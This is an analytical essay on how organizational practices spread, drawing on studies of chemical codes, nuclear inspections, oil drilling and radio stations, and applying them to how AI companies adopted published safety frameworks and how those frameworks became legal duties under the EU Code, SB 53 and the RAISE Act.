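Members of a group may act alike because they react to each other's behavior, react to each other's circumstances, or face the same circumstances. Only the first is copying. In an invented example, each AI company rates the danger of its own models in points and decides how many weeks to test them. If companies copy, each tests for one week per point plus half the industry's average testing time. With an average danger of 4 points, the average company tests for 8 weeks, since 8 is 4 plus half of 8. A company whose models rate 6 points tests for 10 weeks.

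Suppose instead that companies ignore each other's tests, but governments worry about the whole industry and make every company add a week for each point of average danger. The average company again tests for 8 weeks, and the company with 6 points of danger tests for 10. No amount of data on danger and test lengths can distinguish the two cases. But a campaigner needs to know which is real, because convincing every company to test for one more week raises the average by two weeks if companies copy each other and by only one if they don't.

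Manski found that researchers can't separate peer influence from other reasons that members of a group act alike unless they already know who belongs to whose comparison group, and even then they may not be able to. The twelve AI companies with published safety frameworks probably all watch each other, so they would form a single group with no other group to compare it with.

Many researchers try to get around the problem with event histories. For each organization that hasn't yet adopted a practice, they estimate the chance that it will do so in the next month or year, which they call the hazard rate. They then check whether this rate depends on the organization's own traits or on what others have already done. The order of events helps, because an organization can only copy what has already happened, but it doesn't prove copying. If inspectors enforcing a law visit large companies first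 and small ones later, the small companies will appear to copy the large ones.

### What the shape of an adoption curve can rule out

Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, showed that the shape of an adoption curve can rule out some explanations for how a practice spread, even when researchers know only how many organizations had adopted it by each date. In the table, p is the share of organizations that have adopted, and λ and γ are rates.

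| How the practice spreads | Speed of adoption | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations take time to act on news | λ(1 − p) | Fastest at the start, then ever slower |
| Organizations adopt after contact with an adopter or an outside source | (λp + γ)(1 − p) | Cannot speed up after half have adopted |
| Organizations adopt once enough others have | λ[F(p) − p] | Can speed up well beyond half, or stop early |
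| Organizations adopt once earlier adopters' results convince them | Depends on costs and beliefs | Can speed up well beyond half |

If organizations merely take time to act, the number of new adopters in each period falls from the start, because fewer organizations are left to adopt. This is true no matter how much their speeds differ, since the fast ones adopt first and the slow ones remain.

If a practice spreads by contact, organizations learn of it from adopters at rate λ and from outside sources, such as advertising, at rate γ. The speed of adoption divided by p(1 − p), where p is the share of organizations that have adopted, then equals λ + γ/p, which falls as p grows. Young proved that this ratio also falls however the two rates vary among organizations. Suppose 100 hospitals are considering a new checklist, and the number of adopters rises from 10 to 14 in one month and from 60 to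 75 in a later month. The ratio has risen from 0.04/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.44 to 0.15/(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.63, so contact at steady rates can't explain the curve. Possible explanations include a new law, good results among adopters, and hospitals that wait until enough others have adopted.

In a threshold model, F(p) is the share of organizations willing to adopt a practice once a share p has adopted it. Adoption stops at the lowest p where F(p) equals p, because everyone willing to adopt at that point already has. In one of Young's examples, adoption stops at one half.

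Learning is harder to tell from conformity, since both can produce curves that speed up late. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation diffusion in time and space*, compared models in which people learn from each other with models in which people differ in when adoption becomes worthwhile, and found that a typical adoption curve fits either. Young himself thinks the shape of a curve is no substitute for good data on individuals. He also assumes a large population whose members meet at random, but the curve for the twelve AI companies would look different if just one had published its framework a few months earlier.

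### Early and late adopters

Researchers can learn more about how a practice spreads by asking which organizations adopted it early and what exactly they adopted. In the late nineteenth century, many American cities gave municipal jobs to supporters of the winning party. Civil service reform replaced this with examinations and protection against dismissal. Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations*, followed the reform's spread between 1880 and 1935. Where a state required the reform, cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and until about 1915 a city's own characteristics predicted whether it would adopt, which suggests that the reform solved a problem these cities had. Later, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that by then people had come to expect the reform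 of any properly run city.

Part of this result could have occurred even if no city cared about appearances. If the cities with the worst problems reformed first, the remaining cities would have differed less in how much they needed reform, so need would have predicted later adoption less well.

A study of hospitals avoids some of this difficulty because it covers what each hospital adopted as well as when. *Customization or Conformity* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) combined a survey with archival records on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study total quality management, a program in which teams of employees use data to find and remove the causes of errors. Early adopters adapted the program to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters took the standard form and gained legitimacy, meaning the approval of the people and organizations they depended on.

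If late adopters had chosen the standard form because early adopters had shown it was the best version, they should have become more efficient too. The finding fits companies that seek approval better than companies that wait for results, since those that wait should adopt a corrected version. It is weaker evidence that imitation causes poor results, because hospitals that adopt a program early may also have better managers.

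A dozen AI companies are too few to repeat this statistical analysis, but anyone can read the published frameworks and see whether the later ones fit their companies' own models or just repeat the headings of earlier ones. The early adopters' advantage may not carry over to AI, because hospitals, like traders, soon see whether a change worked, while AI developers rarely do.

Adopting the name of a practice is much easier than changing how people work. Zbaracki (1998), in *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management*, used in-depth interviews to compare what managers told others about their quality programs with what had actually happened. Managers heard success stories, based their own programs on them, and then passed on mostly their own successes, so each new adopter heard an account that was better than the programs' actual results. This can happen without anyone being dishonest,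 and it could easily happen among AI companies, which decide which test results and lessons to publish.

The management theorist Eric Abrahamson argued in 1991 that researchers too readily assume that practices spread because they work. In his account, organizations reliably choose useful practices over useless ones only when they know what they want, can judge what works and decide independently. Otherwise they may adopt useless practices or drop useful ones because they imitate each other, follow fashions promoted by consultants and business schools, or yield to a powerful outsider such as a government. AI developers can rarely judge how well a safety practice prevents disasters, so by Abrahamson's reasoning its popularity is poor evidence that it works.

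### Pressure from customers and governments

ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for managing quality. A company documents how it controls its work, and an outside auditor certifies that it meets the standard. The certificate covers the company's procedures and does not guarantee good products. Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002) used regressions on data from 85 countries between 1993 and 1998 to study why certificates became common sooner in some countries than in others. They found that the main pressure to certify came from governments and foreign multinationals. Countries with close trade ties also influenced each other, as did countries in similar trading positions, whose companies had reason to learn from and keep up with each other.

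A parts maker that loses a multinational's orders may go bankrupt, so it gets the ISO certificate the multinational demands. AI developers are in a stronger position because few companies can offer a comparable model. A bank that wants its AI supplier to run novice trials can threaten to leave only if an equally good developer already runs them. Customers are therefore more likely to get other developers to copy a safety practice than to get the first developer to adopt it. Large buyers also tend to demand what they can easily check, such as a certificate, and from AI developers that would mostly be documents.

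### Chemical companies: a code without sanctions

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People who didn't live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could not save its reputation alone. According to Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, such codes appear only in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves.

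The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code has ten principles and more than 100 management practices but sets no limits on pollution. Members had to reduce their waste continually, for example, but chose the targets and methods themselves, so in principle a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company rated its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

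Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three ways such a code can fail. Dirty companies may join to hide behind the good reputation of the others (adverse selection), members may do less than they promised after joining (moral hazard), and outsiders may benefit from the industry's improved reputation without doing anything (free riding). But a code without penalties could still succeed, because members can shame laggards in private, absorb new values and exchange useful methods.

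King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested which of these effects was stronger. They used the toxic emissions reports that American plants have had to file with the government since 1987, and covered 3,606 plants of about 1,500 companies up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions.

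Large, well-known companies that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Companies that polluted more than comparable ones were also more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than other companies, by 0.045 a year on a scale where the yearly change typically varied by about 0.4. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during those years. The study is therefore good evidence that the code did not speed up its members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

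Compared with the years before the code, nonmembers cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster from 1990 on, and members less than 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Another possibility is that members had already made the easy improvements, or reported their emissions more fully. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and Lenox later attributed the progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

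The study measures routine pollution, although an accident had ruined the industry's reputation. Accidents are too rare to rank companies by, so Responsible Care may have made plants safer in ways the data don't capture. The problem is worse for AI companies. Their frameworks are meant to prevent rare disasters, and they have no equivalent of the emissions reports that let outsiders discover that membership made little difference to pollution.

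*Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), an Australian study of the same program, also found that companies' conflicting interests weakened it. The industry eventually changed the program. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security program included third-party checks. According to King's later account for Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal government report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the program. Adoption on paper can thus be a step toward stronger practice, but in this case it took about a decade and independent data.

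### Nuclear plants: a code with a regulator behind it

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could shut down the whole industry.

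Chemical companies shared a fate as well, and so do AI companies. The difference lies in what happened to a company that lagged behind.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Each company rated itself | Visiting teams inspect and rate each plant |
| Pressure from peers | Meetings, workshops and offers of help | Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others |
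| Insurers | No formal role | The industry's own insurer takes the ratings into account |
| Government | No link to a regulator | INPO can alert the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant |
| Members | About 180 competing companies | Fewer companies, which competed less |

INPO's inspections made private evidence visible to people who could act on it. A chief executive whose plant had a poor rating had to face colleagues who knew that an accident there would harm their companies too. INPO could also go to the regulator, and had done so twice by the time King and Lenox wrote. In one case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did its own inspection and ordered the plant to close. They quote Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Such a threat probably works mostly by getting plants to improve before anyone has to carry it out.

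King and Lenox conclude from the comparison that industry codes may need explicit sanctions by "informed outsiders", such as a state agency, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaign groups with access to data on each company. The outsiders have to be independent because a trade association has an interest in its members' reputation, and antitrust law often restricts how far competitors may punish each other. In a later account, King adds that effective programs have forums where members can negotiate new rules as conditions change.

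But the nuclear evidence is weaker than the chemical evidence. There is no group of nonmember plants to compare with INPO's members, and the two industries differ in every row of the table, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Plants might also have become safer without INPO, because the Three Mile Island accident led to both INPO and stricter regulation. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that regulations increased and enforcement tightened after the accident, at least until a Republican Congress targeted them in the 1990s.

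Enforcement may also produce compliance without better safety. *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988) examined how nuclear plants introduced the safety reviews that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required after Three Mile Island. Plants with poor safety records tended to follow the rules to the letter, and their safety stayed poor, while plants with good records tended to keep their autonomy and adapt the reviews, and their safety stayed good. This resembles the difference between early and late adopters among hospitals. The study doesn't show that following the rules to the letter made plants less safe, since a plant with weak management may be unable to do anything else, and a regulator may allow it less freedom. Still, a regulator that requires every company to adopt the best company's practice shouldn't expect the same results from all of them.

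AI resembles nuclear power in that few companies matter and one disaster could turn the public against them all, but AI developers face more competition. Government regulation protected power companies from much of it, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs didn't risk permanently losing its customers to a rival. In the tipping model, the loss d from being more careful than one's competitors was close to zero. For a leading AI developer, d may be the largest cost, which makes it harder to admit problems to competitors and more tempting to hide them. Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly clear idea of what a well-run reactor looks like, while testers of AI models are still working out what to look for.

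### Oil companies: waiting for the neighbors' wells

Unlike studies of codes, the drilling records behind the waiting models show directly how long companies wait when they can learn from each other. *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) covers 2,255 leases off Texas and Louisiana that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979. A company lost a lease if it hadn't begun to explore within five years. Drilling a well took about three months and cost around $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only about half of the explored tracts produced any revenue. The table gives the hazard rate, the share of still undrilled leases on which companies began drilling in each year.

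| Year of the lease | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with up to 10 leases | 34% | 25% | 19% | 14% | 35% |
| Areas with more than 20 leases | 32% | 23% | 15% | 17% | 30% |

Companies drill their most promising tracts first, which explains why the rate falls but not why it jumps at the end. The leases left by then were on average the least promising, and wells drilled in the last year were less likely to find anything worth producing. One would expect this jump if companies had been hoping that a neighbor would drill first and then ran out of time. Companies never drilled 24 percent of the leases, although they had paid an average of almost $3 million for each of these.

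A single owner of all the leases in an area would have drilled one well, looked at the result and then decided about the next. At three months per well, small areas would have been finished long before the deadline. But in 69 of the 201 areas with up to ten leases, companies were still starting wells on new tracts in the fifth year. These 69 areas had five leases on average, compared with about three in the areas where drilling ended earlier. Hendricks and Porter think companies may have coordinated where there were very few leases. That would be encouraging for an industry with three leading developers, but the evidence is thin, because an area with more leases has more chances of a late well even if its owners coordinate just as well.

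How the companies reacted to each other is less clear than when they drilled. In the first year, a company's own bid was a good predictor of whether it would drill, and by the last year it no longer was, which suggests that companies increasingly relied on what they had learned since the sale. But the number of wells others had drilled nearby encouraged drilling more than the number of successful ones. If companies had only waited for results, successes should have counted for more. One explanation Hendricks and Porter offer is that companies could see a neighbor drilling before they knew the outcome, and took it as a sign that the neighbor was optimistic. In that case, companies were both waiting for results and drawing inferences from each other's choices, and even data on the date and outcome of every well can't fully separate the two.

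The companies could have made agreements, and US law allowed most joint bids. Hendricks and Porter suspect that companies held back because coordinating would have required them to reveal how they interpreted seismic data, a skill that gave them an advantage in the next auction. AI developers have the same reason to be secretive, since a thorough account of how they test a model may reveal how they built it.

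Two other features of oil drilling apply less well to AI. Every lease had an end date, which forced a decision, while an AI company can put off novice trials indefinitely unless a law sets a deadline. A productive well is also hard to hide, because the owner has to drill more wells to exploit it. A developer whose trial finds that its model helps novices build a weapon can keep the result secret, so rivals waiting for it may never learn it.

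### Radio stations: abandonment can spread too

Most studies of how practices spread end once everyone has adopted them. Greve's *Jumping Ship* (1995) instead examines why organizations abandon practices. Greve theorizes that managers can't know how well their current strategy or the alternatives will do, so they look at what others in the industry are doing. He tested this on radio stations that, according to the website Business Psychology, dropped the Easy Listening format between 1984 and 1993. Stations were more likely to abandon their format after others had done so, and were influenced most by stations they could easily observe. Abandonment therefore spread between cities through links between stations.

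Business Psychology reports that a station was 14 times as likely to drop the format if a sister station under the same owner had done so, 2.4 times as likely after a change of ownership, and 1,800 times as likely if a station it met in another market had done so. The last figure can't be a simple multiple, because if even one station in a thousand would otherwise have dropped the format in a given month, multiplying that chance by 1,800 would give more than 100 percent. The figure probably compares extreme cases in the statistical model, such as none of a station's contacts having dropped the format and all of them having done so. The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

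The reflection problem also applies to the influence of sister stations. An owner with ten stations may decide to drop a format at all of them and carry out the decision one city at a time. This would look like contagion in the data, though no station copied another. Evidence of influence between stations with different owners is more convincing, but a shrinking audience could still lead them all to drop the format. Greve names competition as another possible reason for abandonment.

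In a companion study, *Patterns of competition* (1996), Greve used event histories to track how radio stations adopted a new market position, and argued that uncertainty leads stations to imitate when adopting a position too. Together, the two studies suggest that the uncertainty that helps a practice spread can later help end it, which fits the fragility of information cascades.

Each radio station could see only some of its hundreds of counterparts. The leading AI companies all follow each other's announcements closely, so if one dropped a safety practice, the others would all learn of it at once, and a researcher could not trace its influence by comparing companies that knew with companies that didn't. Radio stations also got frequent audience figures, which soon showed whether a change had been a mistake. An AI developer that drops a safety practice saves time and money immediately and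 may go years without an accident, so its rivals will see the savings long before any harm.

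## How safety frameworks spread among AI companies

The dates and wording of the published safety frameworks give some evidence of why AI companies adopted them.

### From one framework to twelve

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic developed the policy with METR, which made a broader proposal later that month. OpenAI followed with its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

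Days later, on May 21, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as February 10, 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits the companies to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they chose them. They promised not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later: Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

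| Date | New frameworks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 |
| 2025, mostly in early February | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42, xAI, NVIDIA | 12 |

All twelve companies had signed the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists the signers that did not fulfill them. IBM summarized its existing rules for AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six others published nothing: 01.AI, MiniMax, Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

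Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud still had no published framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral and Z.ai had promised one in Seoul, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had not. In December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a separate pledge with fifteen other Chinese companies, organized by a state-backed industry alliance, to test models before release and throughout their use. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

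In July 2025 the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" as an example for Chinese developers. Nearly a year later, none of the three Chinese companies in the index had published its own. Chinese developers already have to register public-facing models and pass a security assessment, so publishing a voluntary framework may do little to improve their standing with the government, whose approval they need most.

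### What the twelve frameworks have in common

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or by outsiders | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Weight security | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
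| When and how often to run evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| An effort to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

A company can satisfy the three elements at the top in many ways and with little effort. The elements that could force it to delay a product are less common, although every signer had promised thresholds and, in the extreme, a halt. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have frameworks with thresholds and conditions for halting both release and development. The other six companies published a framework, as promised, but left out part of what they had promised to include.

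Some of the thresholds that companies have set are strikingly similar. Anthropic's concerns a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a biological or similar weapon. OpenAI's concerns meaningful help for a novice with basic relevant training, and Microsoft's includes meaningful help for someone with a science or engineering education. G42's refers to a person with only introductory experience in biology. The companies could have chosen a much lower or higher level of expertise.

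But they measure the help against different baselines. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model "would uniquely enable" an attack, which it can't do if a competitor's model is equally helpful. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. The frameworks also differ in the dangers they cover. Cohere's mainly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, and Cohere rejects the risk of self-replicating AI on the grounds that research on it is still immature.

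In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five of the frameworks with international risk management standards. They also found that the frameworks increasingly share an overall structure but differ in terminology, process and implementation. Anthropic, for instance, gives one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a central role in safety decisions, while OpenAI has an advisory group. The frameworks often don't explain why a company chose a particular threshold or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

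### Practices nobody has invented and practices nobody has copied

Stelling and colleagues grouped their 65 criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, into four equally weighted parts. One criterion, for example, is whether a company defines the greatest risk it will accept in each area. Two researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, and two others reviewed all 780 scores. Firm promises received higher scores than discretionary ones.

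Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a framework would get if it combined the best provision any company has written on each criterion.

| Part | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
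| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which dangers to look for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the wide gap in governance scores reflects an adoption problem. Banks and nuclear plants have had risk officers, audits and board committees for decades, and some AI companies describe their own versions. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer for years, yet eight of the twelve companies score zero for having an executive in charge of risk. The low top scores for analysis may instead reflect an innovation problem. No company scores even 25 percent for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify, perhaps because nobody knows how to do it well for AI.

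The two problems call for different remedies. Someone who wants companies to appoint a risk officer can point to Anthropic's, and a company that refuses can't claim the idea is impractical. Finding a good way to measure acceptable risk is more like the volunteer's dilemma, and publishing more frameworks won't solve that problem.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because a company that employs an executive who can stop a release risks delays as well as paying a salary. The ceiling is also probably higher than any leading developer would accept. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and such companies may find it easier to make promises that they will seldom have to carry out. The nonprofit SaferAI, which employs the people who scored the frameworks, also helped write G42's, which came third. The scores measure only what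 a company has written. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although its framework commits it to sharing evaluation results.

Cascade theory predicts that companies herd more on having a safety framework than on what it says, which broadly matches the record. The twelve frameworks vary a great deal in strength, and no other company fully copied Anthropic's risk officer. But two details fit the theory badly. A promise to halt development should have spread as widely as the frameworks themselves, because it is just as visible and a company either makes it or doesn't. Four of the twelve companies left it out. The thresholds concerning novices and biological weapons could have varied by degrees, yet several companies chose nearly the same one. The burden of a promise to halt explains its absence better than its visibility does, and shared advice may explain the similar thresholds.

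### What the first mover explains

OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic published its own, and Google DeepMind followed eight months after Anthropic. Both acted before anyone could know whether such frameworks prevent harm. The timing is consistent with both companies inferring from Anthropic's choice that a framework was worthwhile. But both were also under pressure from governments. According to SecurityWeek, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that had agreed in 2023 to voluntary safeguards brokered by the White House. That autumn, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety and the UK held the first AI Safety Summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been responding to the same pressure as Anthropic.

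Imitation is a weaker explanation for the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The three strongest developers had published theirs by May 2024. The other three had the staff to write their own that summer if the example had persuaded them, but they waited until the deadline.

The companies that published frameworks around the February 2025 deadline were probably not waiting for results either. Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards that May, so in February nobody had yet seen what happens when a model reaches a threshold that requires them. The companies could see that publishing a framework had not visibly hurt Anthropic, but that was already true in the summer of 2024, so it doesn't explain why so many published in the same two weeks.

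### What the deadline explains

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. Most of these came out in the days before the Paris summit, much as the oil companies drilled just before their leases expired. xAI is the clearest case. Its February draft consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came out six months late, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A company convinced of a framework's value would have had little reason to publish a mostly empty one.

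Adoption nearly stopped after the deadline, which also suggests that the deadline drove it. If companies had mainly copied each other, the remaining signers should have felt more pressure from twelve frameworks than from five. The eight signers left may simply have been the most reluctant, but a tipping process in which early adopters bring in everybody else would not have stopped before reaching them.

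Nobody enforced the deadline. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, the Paris summit's program left out any follow-up on the promises made in Seoul. Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signers, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not kept every part of the promise. The companies that still published frameworks had made their promises to governments in public, and they probably acted to protect their reputations. This concern was not enough to make Mistral, the leading developer in the summit's host country, France, meet the deadline.

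The deadline therefore acted as a common shock, but Anthropic and METR had helped shape it. The Seoul text calls for thresholds, safeguards tied to them, and a halt if the safeguards fail, the same if-then structure as Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's example may have reached Meta and Amazon through the governments that met in Seoul. We can't tell from the dates whether those governments would have asked for something similar if Anthropic had never published its policy.

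The remaining reason for acting alike is that a practice is worthwhile only if enough others adopt it. This has little effect on whether companies publish frameworks, because writing one takes about the same effort whatever competitors do. It matters more for promises to halt, which several companies have made conditional on their competitors' actions.

### What shared advisers explain

Many of the same people and organizations advised both the companies and the governments. METR, which helped Anthropic with the first framework, offers advice to any company that wants a framework and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. SaferAI helped G42, and Siméon Campos of SaferAI co-wrote the comparison with international standards. Marta Ziosi, the lead author of that comparison, was a vice-chair of a working group for the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*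 (2025). Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chaired another of the working groups, had earlier supported a California bill.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the company policies and the laws evolved together in several places at once, through largely the same experts, campaign groups and companies. On this account, the EU probably did not simply export its rules.

METR has also written example frameworks that any company can adapt. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU Code and, to a lesser extent, on METR's comparison of existing frameworks. A newcomer who starts from it will end up with the structure that earlier companies settled on. That saves work and makes frameworks easier to compare, but it also gives the first designs an advantage, like the early lead in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

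Advice from groups such as METR explains the frameworks' similar structure and wording better than it explains when companies published them. METR's advice was available throughout 2024, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published no frameworks that year. Staff who change employers probably also spread ideas, but they leave fewer traces in public documents.

### Anthropic's assessment of its "race to the top"

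Anthropic had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards. In an assessment published with a new version of the policy on February 24, Anthropic (2026) judged that this had partly happened. It wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It also wrote that some companies had built filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons, and that several governments had begun to require frameworks.

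The filters are the most interesting part of this claim because building and running them costs far more than publishing a document. However, Anthropic doesn't name the companies or give dates, so outsiders can't tell whether they followed Anthropic or reacted to their own test results. The claim about frameworks is true but gives Anthropic generous credit, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also under other pressures at the time.

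Anthropic was less satisfied with its thresholds. It had expected a model crossing one to provide evidence it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low but couldn't prove that it was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Competitors could see that Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution, but the evidence wasn't strong enough to change their minds.

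Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and no single company could provide some of the safeguards its future models would need. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". These problems are plausible, but Anthropic also had a reason to stress them, since the same new version of its framework dropped the company's promise to pause on its own.

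### How the template became a legal duty

In July 2025 the EU published its Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos said that the "safety and security frameworks" the Code asks for are the companies' existing frameworks under another name. California's Senate Bill 53 followed in September, and in December New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

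| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law; the EU can enforce that law since August 2026 | Binding since January 2026 | Binding law, signed in December 2025 |
| Framework | Signers supply it to the AI Office | Developers publish it and must follow it | Developers publish it and must follow it |
| Thresholds | Measurable, with at least one that the model has not reached | Developers describe their own | Developers describe how they test for dangerous abilities |
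| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Developers disclose whether they used any | Developers disclose whether they used any |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral have signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026. Under the Code, companies send their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have one that the public can't see.

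The American laws cover few companies. SB 53 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had exceeded that computing threshold by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI.

The laws also became milder before they were adopted. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The original RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models and required outside evaluations. Legislators removed both provisions, and the final version closely resembles SB 53. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect" in which California's mild law, once passed, became the benchmark for New York and for a bill in Massachusetts. But largely the same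 companies lobbied against strict provisions everywhere, which could have produced similar laws even if no state had looked at another's.

### A raised floor or a weak norm

Anthropic argues that the laws raise the minimum standard. Before SB 53, it told the governor's advisers that no company had to have a safety policy, "and therefore not all companies do". When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. Frameworks became fuller as the American and European deadlines approached, though the Future of Life Institute thinks they still have "weak teeth". A developer covered by SB 53 can no longer withdraw its framework altogether, and it has to report serious incidents.

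Gallagher, who works with The Midas Project, argues that the laws lock in a weak norm because companies write the rules that the law then enforces. Her main example is Anthropic. On December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the framework as the first such plan from a major developer. According to Gallagher, the framework sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Stelling and colleagues also found the voluntary policy more comprehensive and scored it instead of the compliance framework.

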